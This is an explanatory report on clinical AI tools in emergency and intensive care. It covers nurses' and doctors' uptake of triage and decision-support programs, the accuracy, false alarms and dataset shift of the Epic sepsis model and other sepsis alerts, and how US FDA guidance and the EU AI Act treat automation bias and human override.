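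The triage suggestion appears just before a decision the nurse must make for every patient. It is a single number on a familiar scale, and the nurse can act on it with one entry and no separate search. Doctors had to choose to open SHAKED, read its suggestions for a particular patient and decide what to do about them, perhaps after they had already made a plan. SHAKED also covers diagnosis, treatment, imaging and admission, so a doctor could not know before opening it whether it would offer anything new.

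Because nurses had to respond to every suggestion, their use of the triage program could not collapse as use of SHAKED did. Steady use is therefore no better a measure of trust than falling use. A nurse could press "agree" without reading the reasons, just as staff can dismiss frequent alerts out of habit. The change in nurses' decisions is better evidence of reliance. The share of patients they rated as low urgency rose by 11.5 percentage points, which would be hard to explain if most nurses had ignored the program.

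The results for length of stay are hard to compare. Before the program, the middle half of visits to the American departments lasted from about three to nine hours. If stays at Rambam varied as much and each unit had half of the 1,138 patients, the trial's margin of error would be about half an hour in either direction, so it could easily have missed a saving of 15.6 minutes, the size of the effect in the triage study.

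The two programs also differ in country, profession and type of AI, so the comparison does not prove that design caused the difference. A hospital could test this by showing doctors SHAKED's advice as an automatic one-line suggestion on some shifts and having them click a button to open the program for the same advice on others.

Hospital staff can also keep using a language model when they aren't required to. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant inside the patient record system of a European university hospital. In a one-month pilot, 18 of 28 senior physicians used it every day and five gave up after first trying it. After the hospital made it available to everyone, 1,028 people used it over five months, more than half of them at least weekly. They mostly asked it to find information, summarise records and draft notes,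 which they would otherwise have had to do themselves.

However, these users had 14,910 conversations with the assistant in five months, an average of about 14 or 15 each. A doctor who asks one question a week counts as a regular user by this standard, whereas an emergency doctor who consulted SHAKED for 30% of patients would open it several times a shift. Whether use has "lasted" therefore depends partly on how often a hospital expects staff to need the tool.

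### What emergency and intensive care staff say they want

In their survey of 57 American clinicians, which found less trust in AI for sicker patients, Darla and colleagues also asked what would matter if a hospital introduced such a tool. Avoiding disruption to their work came first, with 91% rating it highly, followed by good patient outcomes (88%), agreement with clinical judgement (84%), clear recommendations (81%), an intuitive screen (75%) and training (70%). With so few respondents, the order of the top few could be due to chance.

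One of the 11 clinicians interviewed, a nurse, said that people would avoid even a great tool "if you make it harder to use or make me click more". This fits the explanation that extra effort put doctors off SHAKED. But the 22 survey respondents who had used AI at work ranked the obstacles differently. Twelve named lack of trust and 12 named insufficient training, while only seven named disruption to their work. Trust may matter more to clinicians once they have seen a tool's advice, or those with doubts may have been more willing to mention them.

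Ten of the 11 interviewees preferred a mock alert that they could opt into over one that they had to opt out of. People can want control over whether they accept advice without wanting extra work to see it, so this preference does not necessarily favour a program like SHAKED, which doctors open when they wish, over the triage program, which showed its suggestion automatically and left the decision to the nurse. The mock alerts also differed in wording, so the interviews cannot show which feature people liked.

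Eight interviewees also preferred an alert that did not mention AI, and one intensive care physician said that people were "just getting burnt out by the term". But all 57 survey respondents rated transparency about how AI reaches its output as important or very important. A hospital that left out the label to encourage use would make it harder for staff to judge what kind of advice they were getting.

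Five of the interviewees also worked through a case of septic shock, a life-threatening fall in blood pressure caused by infection. They saw little use for AI in routine steps such as the first fluids and antibiotics, for which they already had protocols. They were more interested in help with harder decisions, such as how much more fluid to give and which drug to use to raise the blood pressure, if they could trust the data. The sickest patients need the most decisions of this kind, but staff in the survey trusted AI less for those patients. Clinicians may therefore want advice most in the cases where they are least ready to believe it, and counting how often they open a program would not distinguish wanting its advice from believing it.

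## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Doctors had to open SHAKED to see its advice, but a sepsis alert appears automatically when a program calculates that a patient's risk is high. Early sepsis is easy to miss and delaying treatment is dangerous, so hospitals have long used automatic warnings. In 2022, 65% of American hospitals had alerts that applied a few simple rules to signs such as temperature and heart rate, according to the CDC's *Sepsis Program Activities in Acute Care Hospitals*. Programs that use machine learning are replacing these rules. Hundreds of hospitals have installed the same commercial program, so researchers can compare its performance across places and years.

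### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which makes electronic record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and staff receive an alert if the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays in the university's hospital. Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of these stays (7%). At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the stays with sepsis.

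Researchers usually summarise such a model's performance by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The Michigan researchers found an AUROC of 0.63, lower than Epic had reported. One of them explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise.

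Many of the correct alerts were of little use because the patients had received antibiotics in time. The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, and only 183 of those stays, about one in 38, involved a patient with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined the timing of the scores in 77,582 stays at the same hospital.

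| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria, though some of these orders may have been routine. The model used antibiotics as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. The model was no better than chance at identifying patients whom nobody had begun to test or treat.

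The results were also poor in two county emergency departments in Texas. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the alert caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window and 7.6% of alerts were correct. The median warning time was zero minutes, so at least half of the warnings came no earlier than the sepsis itself.

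### Seven false alarms for each correct alert

We can calculate the share of alerts that are correct, called the positive predictive value, from three numbers. In the 2021 Michigan test, 7% of patients had sepsis. The model flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and left about 83% of those without sepsis unflagged (its specificity).

| Per 1,000 patients | Alert | No alert | Total |
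|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| No sepsis | 158 | 772 | 930 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Only 23 of the 181 alerts, or about one in eight, are right, mainly because sepsis is uncommon. Flagging even a modest share of the 930 patients without it produces many false alarms. A model that caught all 70 cases with the same specificity would still be wrong in more than two thirds of its alerts. In a department where only 2% of patients had sepsis, the original model would be right about once in 26 alerts.

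A patient's chance of having sepsis is 7% overall, about 13% with an alert, and still about 6% without one. Staff who take a missing alert as reassurance, as the medical students in the prescribing experiment did, would therefore make a serious mistake.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing or overlooking alerts after receiving too many false or unhelpful ones. If checking one alert takes five minutes, checking all 181 in the table would take about 15 hours, or roughly 40 minutes for each patient found to have sepsis, so busy staff have a good reason to spend that time elsewhere.

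Nurses also learn from experience to expect false alarms. If one alert in eight is right, about a quarter of nurses would see only false alarms in their first ten alerts. If one of these nurses began by expecting half of alerts to be right, the learning rule described earlier, with *α* at 0.1, would lower that expectation to 17%. This is close to the true rate of 12.5%, so alert fatigue can develop even when trust is well calibrated. But a nurse who dismissed every alert would miss the one flagged patient in eight who has sepsis.

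STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that the first Epic model sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off. This supports the idea that false alarms reduce reliance, but doesn't measure the effect. To demonstrate alert fatigue, a study would need to track how often the same staff responded to alerts as false alarms accumulated, and adjust for their workload.

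### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can adjust using their own past records. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. The new version had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the old one, in a 2025 evaluation by Currey and Tarabichi in the emergency department of a hospital that serves many poor patients.

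Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four health systems. For each system, they found the threshold at which the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases.

| Revised model | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
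| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that flags 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one in every system, but how much staff could trust it still depended on where they worked. A flagged patient in Oregon was twice as likely to have sepsis as one in Michigan. The thresholds differed so much that a hospital copying another's setting could miss far more cases than it expected.

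MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower share of correct alerts than Oregon, because fewer of its patients had sepsis. Wong and colleagues think the model works best for infections patients already have when they arrive at the hospital, and less well in specialist centres with complicated patients. The original model showed a similar pattern. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, describes a study of nine hospitals in which that model performed worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

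At Michigan, the new version caught 60% of sepsis cases, up from 33% in the 2021 test, while the share of alerts that were correct stayed almost the same (13%, compared with 12%). The two tests defined sepsis differently, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, they show how a model can improve without staff noticing, because nurses see the false alarms but are not told which cases the old version would have missed.

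The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if a complete blood count is not yet available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a count. At Michigan, these were 30% of all sepsis cases. If we count them as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases. Emergency doctors most need a warning in the first hour, when they know least about the patient.

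Other models have remained accurate in new settings. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model developed by Duke University's health system, on 205,005 emergency department visits in another health system in 2020 and 2021. Its AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960.

### The pandemic and dataset shift

COVID-19 changed the mix of patients in American hospitals within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the original Epic model before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

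| Weeks from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in the 24 hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 1 after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before and three weeks after the first case, daily alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left a sicker group of patients, but that alone cannot explain the increase. Even if none of the absent patients would have triggered alerts, the number of alerts would have stayed the same, and the share of patients with alerts would have risen only to about 14%.

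The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the extra alerts to dataset shift. The model had learned to associate fever with bacterial sepsis, but many patients now had a fever because of a virus.

This explanation is plausible, but the study of 24 hospitals did not measure whether the alerts had become less accurate. COVID-19 can make patients dangerously ill, so some of the extra alerts may have been for patients who needed urgent care. Even then, the usual response to a sepsis alert could have been wrong, because hospitals had designed it for bacterial infections.

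New technology can also cause dataset shift. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of more sensitive blood tests for heart muscle damage, which change what a detectable result means.

### Who noticed the problem

Nurses at Michigan were the first to notice that there were too many alerts. Their reports led the hospital's committee for clinical AI, which had the authority to switch the model off, to pause it. The committee might have acted later without those reports, and the nurses might have been left to ignore the alerts one by one if there had been no committee.

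However, the nurses noticed a sudden rise in the number of alerts, which is much easier to see than a fall in accuracy. The committee could have detected the rise by counting alerts. In the first week after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, the number of alerts was slightly lower than before, but the share of patients with an alert had already begun to rise. With a daily chart of that share, the committee might have noticed the problem before the extra alerts became a burden.

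Slow changes are harder to notice from the bedside. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) describes models that researchers built to imitate commercial sepsis programs and tested on hospital records. One model, which used the same kinds of patient data as Epic's, saw its AUROC fall from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade. This shows that a useful model can deteriorate until it is little better than guessing, though Epic's own model may not have declined by this much.

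If the share of correct alerts falls from 25% to 15%, a doctor would expect five correct alerts out of 20 before the change and three out of 20 after it, a difference the doctor could easily attribute to chance. The doctor may not learn the final diagnoses either, and trust can even rise if errors go unnoticed. A monitoring team that pools 1,000 alerts from each period would expect 250 correct ones before the change and 150 after it, which is far too large a difference to be due to chance.

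Finlayson and colleagues therefore give clinicians and the committee different jobs. Clinicians report predictions that don't make sense and changes in practice that the technical staff may not know about, such as a new way of recording symptoms. The committee tracks accuracy, patients and software changes, and tells clinicians what it did about their reports. Staff who never hear back may stop reporting and ignore the alerts.

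Hospitals also have to decide how many alerts their staff can handle. Karandeep Singh, who led Michigan's AI committee, said in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals have a limited capacity to respond. During a surge, an accurate model could still produce more alerts than staff can answer.

### How clinicians responded to TREWS

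The response to the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) was very different. According to Scientific American, about 2,000 staff at five sites affiliated with Johns Hopkins Medicine used it over two years, in more than 760,000 patient encounters.

*Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) reports that doctors and other senior clinicians at these sites evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those as sepsis, or about one in three of all alerts. The system flagged 82% of the sepsis cases that the researchers later identified.

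Staff who had dealt with a TREWS alert before were more likely to respond to the next one, whereas alert fatigue would have made them less likely to. The alerts may have been right often enough for staff to find them worth checking, or people who liked the system may have kept using it. Doctors' confirmations of alerts also measure agreement rather than accuracy, since an alert can persuade a doctor that a doubtful case is sepsis.

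Smith, in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, notes that AI tools for detecting sepsis had shown little measurable benefit for years before TREWS. In a separate study, Henry and colleagues interviewed clinicians about how they came to trust the system. The clinicians saw themselves as working with it rather than substituting it for their own judgement. Their trust grew as they gained experience with its alerts and as experts endorsed it, and it helped that the system left decisions to them. They did not need a deep understanding of machine learning to trust it.

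The trauma clinicians who complained that nobody had explained how the AI was trained had seen its recommendations in only six cases, while the Johns Hopkins staff had months to compare alerts with what they saw in patients. Repeated experience may make up for a lack of technical knowledge. But interviews about trust cannot show whether the clinicians trusted the system as much as its accuracy justified.

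### Deaths after TREWS and COMPOSER

Patients with sepsis were less likely to die in hospital if clinicians acted on the TREWS alert within three hours. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports a difference of 3.3 percentage points. The comparison involved 6,877 patients whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*.

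All of these patients had an alert, so the study compared quick responses with slow or missing ones, not hospitals with and without TREWS. Doctors probably responded faster when the signs of sepsis were clear than when another illness obscured them. Patients may also have waited longer on overcrowded shifts, when the rest of their care was worse too. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but only those contained in the records. Suchi Saria, the senior researcher, also founded Bayesian Health, which develops the technology commercially.

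COMPOSER, a sepsis alert system at UC San Diego Health, uses more than 150 pieces of information about each patient. Ya Libnan's *When every minute matters* (2026) reports a study of more than 6,200 patients with sepsis in which deaths in hospital were 17% lower, in relative terms, after the hospital introduced the system than before. Other changes over the same period could have contributed.

A change in who counts as having sepsis can also produce such a fall. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients with sepsis die in the year before a hospital introduces alerts. The next year, the same number die, but staff look harder for sepsis and also diagnose 200 patients with milder sepsis, all of whom survive. The death rate drops from 10% to 8.3%, a relative fall of 17%, although the alerts have saved nobody. There is no evidence that this happened in San Diego, but researchers making a before-and-after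 comparison have to rule it out.

*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts, but pooling does not remove any bias that many of the studies share.

### Randomised trials

Randomised trials give firmer evidence, although few have tested machine learning alerts in emergency departments. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two. In the first, 598 emergency patients with sepsis received either standard care alone or standard care plus an early warning in the record and an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warning and message, compared with 3.0 hours under standard care alone. Patients in the warning group also spent more of the first 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days compared with 22.5).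 The pharmacist may have contributed as much to these results as the warning.

In the other trial, at a Thai hospital, machine learning alerts raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median wait fell only from 50 to 46 minutes, perhaps because most patients were already getting antibiotics quickly.

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent trial, which tested a much simpler alert based on a short score of breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. The trial took place on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals, and the alert was turned on in another five randomly chosen wards every two months. Until a ward's alert was turned on, the program calculated alerts without showing them to staff.

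HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* reports that the trial included 60,055 patients. After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was about 15% lower with visible alerts. A simple rule can therefore save lives if staff respond to it, so a model's sophistication is a poor guide to its benefit. But the trial did not cover emergency departments or intensive care units, and it ran through the first year and a half of the pandemic. Since every ward moved from hidden to visible alerts, the researchers had to separate the effect of the alerts from changes over time.

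A 2026 trial used AI to give doctors feedback on how they had treated sepsis, instead of warning them about patients. Clinical Trials Arena reports that, among 301 patients, 82.9% of care met an American quality standard with the feedback and 70.1% without it. Intensive care admissions and deaths did not clearly change. Much of the improvement was on a fluid requirement, and whether care meets it depends on how staff document it, so the feedback may have improved the records more than the treatment.

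### Testing a model without showing its alerts

A hospital can test how trustworthy a model is before staff see its scores by running it silently on real patients. Researchers later compare the scores with what happened to those patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of the revised Epic model on 198,494 visits and stays at Mass General Brigham, a system with nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States.

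The overall AUROC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis that Epic had used to train the model, and 0.94 and 0.85 under two other accepted definitions. With thresholds that balanced missed cases against false alarms, 6% to 11% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the definition. A hospital has to choose a definition before it can measure how often its alerts are right, and its doctors may be using a different one.

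The overall result also hid large differences between groups of patients.

| Patients or setting | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All patients | 0.89 |
| Emergency patients who went home | 0.92 |
| Emergency patients admitted to the hospital | 0.75 |
| Scores calculated in the emergency department | 0.90 |
| Scores calculated on wards | 0.82 |
| Scores calculated in intensive care | 0.76 |

The last three rows concern sepsis within eight hours of each score. More than two thirds of all patients went home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis. These patients were easy to tell apart from seriously ill ones, which raised the overall AUROC. Intensive care doctors have the much harder task of telling which of their very sick patients has sepsis, so they may well be right if they find the alerts less useful than the hospital's overall AUROC suggests.

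Monitoring by subgroup should therefore cover where patients are and how sick they are, as well as age, sex and ethnicity. Dutta and colleagues also found no decline in weekly AUROC, but five and a half months is too short to rule out the slow drift seen in the replica.

It is less clear whether the new version warns doctors before they suspect sepsis. Dutta and colleagues report that it performed no worse when they used only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics or blood cultures. But the AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis.

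### When treatment hides whether an alert was right

Once staff can see the alerts, their responses change the outcomes that the hospital uses to judge the model. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, of whom 20 are developing sepsis. Because of the alerts, doctors treat five of these 20 early enough to prevent organ damage, so their records never show sepsis. A hospital that counts recorded cases will find 15 correct alerts instead of 20 and underestimate the model's accuracy.

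Alerts can also cause the opposite error by making patients without sepsis appear to have it. A common definition of sepsis requires organ damage and a suspected infection, and researchers infer the suspicion from orders for antibiotics and cultures. If an alert prompts doctors to order both for ten patients whose organs are failing for another reason, the records will show ten extra cases of sepsis. The hospital would then count 30 correct alerts if the alerts had prevented no cases, or 25 if both errors occurred.

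Wong and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the second error may have inflated their results. They think the effect was probably small, because they found no significant change in the number of sepsis cases after the new version went live, and all four systems had already been using alerts from the old one. They could not test both versions silently because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

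The best time for a silent test is before a hospital starts using alerts. Afterwards, doctors can review a sample of records, including those of patients without alerts, and use the full history to judge who had sepsis. This avoids relying on orders alone, but it still cannot show how patients who were treated early would have done without that treatment.

To keep checking whether its sepsis alerts work, a hospital would have to keep hiding them for some randomly chosen wards or patients, as the Saudi trial did. It could then compare deaths between the groups to see whether the alerts help, and use the hidden alerts to measure how often the model is right when nobody acts on it. A hospital could justify this while it did not know whether the alerts did more good than harm. Once the evidence showed that they saved lives, it would have to stop hiding them, and would lose its most reliable way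 of checking whether the model was still accurate.

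## US and EU rules on urgent AI advice

A hospital can test whether its alerts help by hiding them from some wards, but only after installing them, whereas regulators can ask for evidence earlier. American and European regulators both recognise that a doctor in a hurry may follow bad advice. In the United States, urgency helps to determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a program as a medical device. In the European Union, developers of high-risk AI will have to help users stay alert to automation bias.

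### The four American criteria

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some clinical decision support out of the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains the four criteria that such software must meet:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
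2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the developer does not intend them to rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

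A program that fails any of the four criteria remains a device, and its developer may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it. The first criterion depends on the kind of data the program analyses. A program that analyses a continuous heart tracing is a device because the tracing is a pattern, whereas a single potassium result is medical information.

The fourth criterion concerns verification. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by describing the intended users and patients, listing the data the program needs, and explaining in plain language how they built and tested it. The program should also point out missing or unexpected patient data and show the most important information first. However, a program can meet this criterion without any evidence that doctors review its reasons. The medical students in the prescribing experiment had a handbook on the screen and no time limit,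 but still often failed to look up the unsafe drug.

### Urgent decisions in the 2022 and 2026 guidance

The FDA's September 2022 guidance covered urgency under the third criterion. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) explains that software met this criterion only if it gave no specific directive, did not support time-critical decisions and did not replace the professional's judgement. Software for urgent decisions therefore counted as a device, however well it explained its advice. JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* reports that the FDA's reason was automation bias, which it expected to increase in urgent situations because users have too little time to consider other information.

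The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026. It removed most of the language about urgency from the third criterion and added urgency to the fourth, as the National Law Review reported. One reference to urgency remained under the third criterion, possibly by oversight, until the FDA deleted it in the corrected version of 29 January. The FDA now considers software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" to fail the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for the advice.

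Lawyers disagreed about how much had changed. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* concluded that, by dropping urgency and automation from the third criterion, the FDA had given software more ways to avoid being a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) found no fundamental shift toward deregulation. For urgent advice, Covington's reading fits the text better, since such software still fails one of the four criteria.

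The new reasoning is also easier to defend. The FDA still states that urgency increases automation bias, citing a 2004 conference paper, but the experiments on time pressure described earlier gave mixed results. The fourth criterion doesn't depend on this effect, because a doctor who has no time to review the advice cannot review it.

The FDA has loosened its approach to software that gives a single recommendation. Such software still fails the third criterion, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The National Law Review noted that the FDA had not explained how it would decide whether only one option was appropriate.

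This exception does not cover urgent advice. For example, it can cover a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not one that predicts an event within 24 hours. The FDA also counts software as a device if it uses ECG reports and blood tests to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. The program that rated the man with chest pain as low risk would probably be a device for the same reason.

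### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, imposes duties on developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems but does not ban those systems. Its list of high-risk uses, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*, includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give as an example a tool that prioritises patients in an emergency department, even if it makes no clinical assessment or diagnosis. This example clarifies the entry's awkward grammar, which could be read literally as referring to systems that dispatch triage systems.

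Leaving the decision to a nurse or doctor does not take a system out of the high-risk category. The European Commission explains that classification depends on the system's purpose, which human involvement does not change. Developers can claim an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, such as showing the commander at an accident site where casualties are and their body temperature, without assessing who needs help first.

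Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor its operation, "remain aware" of automation bias, and disregard or override its output.

Awareness may not be enough to change what people do. The students in the prescribing experiment followed most false alerts despite a warning to double-check them. The 2026 amendment to the Act also requires developers and organisations using AI to support their staff's knowledge of AI. However, they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge, according to the amendment text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

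### Application dates and medical devices

The high-risk rules do not yet apply. The amendment, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. European standards bodies had missed two deadlines, and by October they had published only the standard on quality management. Developers therefore had no finished European standard for making users aware of automation bias.

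AI that is also a medical device is separately classed as high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) notes that this includes all devices except some in the lowest risk class. The outside body checks whether the device meets the AI Act's requirements during the ordinary device assessment, so the manufacturer does not need a separate one.

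It is less clear which rules apply when a triage tool is also a medical device. Osborne Clarke reads the draft guidelines as applying both Article 6(1) and Annex III. But the European Commission writes that triage systems fall under Annex III if Article 6(1) does not apply, which suggests that the two are alternatives. The answer could affect whether the developer has to comply in December 2027 or August 2028.

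The manufacturers' association MedTech Europe argued in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that device law already set rigorous requirements and that a second set would add work without improving safety. The EU kept medical devices under the AI Act's high-risk rules, but an amendment allows the Commission to limit some duties, including those in the human oversight article, where device law gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where these limits will apply.

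Medical devices could still become exempt from most of the AI Act's high-risk rules. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) describes a December 2025 proposal to move them to another part of the Act's list of regulated products, where Article 14 does not apply directly.

### A sepsis alert under both systems

The FDA's examples of medical devices include software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts the doctor. It counts as a device because it gives a specific diagnosis or directive and supports an urgent decision. For instance, a program might read emergency department records, calculate that a patient probably has sepsis and tell the doctor to give her fluids and antibiotics immediately. Adding an explanation would not change the program's status, because the doctor would have no time to study it. If the decision is not urgent,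 the agency's exception for single recommendations can cover a program that suggests an antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

In the EU, the alert would almost certainly count as a medical device, because it diagnoses a disease and recommends treatment for an individual. It would then need an outside assessment and would be high-risk under Article 6(1). If it decided which patients doctors should see first, it could also count as a triage system.

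| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the sepsis alert | Medical device | Almost certainly a medical device and high-risk AI |
| Does it matter that a doctor makes the final decision? | Not if the doctor has too little time to review the advice | Not for classification |
| Role of automation bias | Part of the FDA's reason for treating urgent software as a device | Developers must enable users to remain aware of it |
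| Date | Current guidance issued on 29 January 2026 | AI Act duties for devices begin on 2 August 2028 |

The FDA's guidance is not binding, so a developer could argue for a different reading of the statute. The European guidelines are still a draft. Until August 2028, the alert's manufacturer has to comply with European device law but not with Article 14 of the EU AI Act.

To comply with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a developer might show how often an alert has been right in similar hospitals. A doctor could read a figure such as "one in eight" at a glance. It would help them calibrate their trust in the alert in general, but not tell them whether the alert was right about a particular patient.

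### Whether an override is an adequate safeguard

Some critics of regulation think that a doctor's freedom to reject advice is protection enough. The Federation of American Hospitals' *FAH Comments on FDA CDS Draft Guidance* (2020) objected to an earlier draft under which software that "drives" or "guides" decisions would be a device, arguing that a human still makes the decision. Brad Thompson, a lawyer quoted in BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*, objected that in 2022 the FDA had added urgency to the criteria in the law and had severely restricted developers and the physicians who use their products.

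These arguments are partly about the FDA's powers, and a court could accept them without finding that overrides keep patients safe. The fourth criterion does not mention time. The FDA infers that a program cannot enable a review nobody has time to do, which seems reasonable. But an emergency doctor who has just examined a patient may need only seconds to recognise advice as extreme as the doses that most of the intensive care doctors in London stopped.

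Not every developer opposed the FDA's 2022 guidance. MedTech Dive reported that Suchi Saria of Bayesian Health supported it, while Epic declined to comment. Regulation could delay a useful sepsis alert, and patients might die in the meantime. The case for relying on the override is therefore stronger for a program that has already reduced deaths in a trial than for one that nobody has tested on current patients.

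Others doubt that letting a busy doctor override the AI is much of a safeguard. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on developers leaves design and context inadequately addressed as causes of automation bias. They also argue that the duty to make users aware of this bias is hard to enforce. A developer can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many patients each doctor has and how many alerts they receive. Human review can also miss a lot when no alarm is sounding, as it did with the AI-drafted discharge records.

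An override is nominal if doctors use it no more often for wrong advice than for correct advice. For example, if half of a program's alerts are wrong, a doctor might override 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the correct ones on a quiet shift, but 50% of each on a busy shift. The overall override rate is 50% on both shifts, so it doesn't show that the doctor has stopped distinguishing wrong alerts from correct ones on the busy shift. A regulator could ask developers to measure the override rates for wrong and correct alerts separately, at realistic workloads, before relying on the doctor as a safeguard.

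A different proposal is to move oversight from individuals to institutions. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Green's suggestion that institutions justify and evaluate an AI system and submit it to democratic review. Michigan's committee, which paused the sepsis alerts during the pandemic, provided some of this oversight. However, a committee cannot act quickly enough to stop a wrong treatment in an emergency.

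### Liability for following or rejecting advice

Neither the FDA's guidance nor Article 14 determines who must compensate an injured patient. In the United States, malpractice is mainly a matter of state law, and courts generally ask whether the doctor acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have in the same circumstances. Many European countries use a similar test. Urgency is one of those circumstances, so courts should expect fewer checks from a doctor who had one minute than from one who had an hour.

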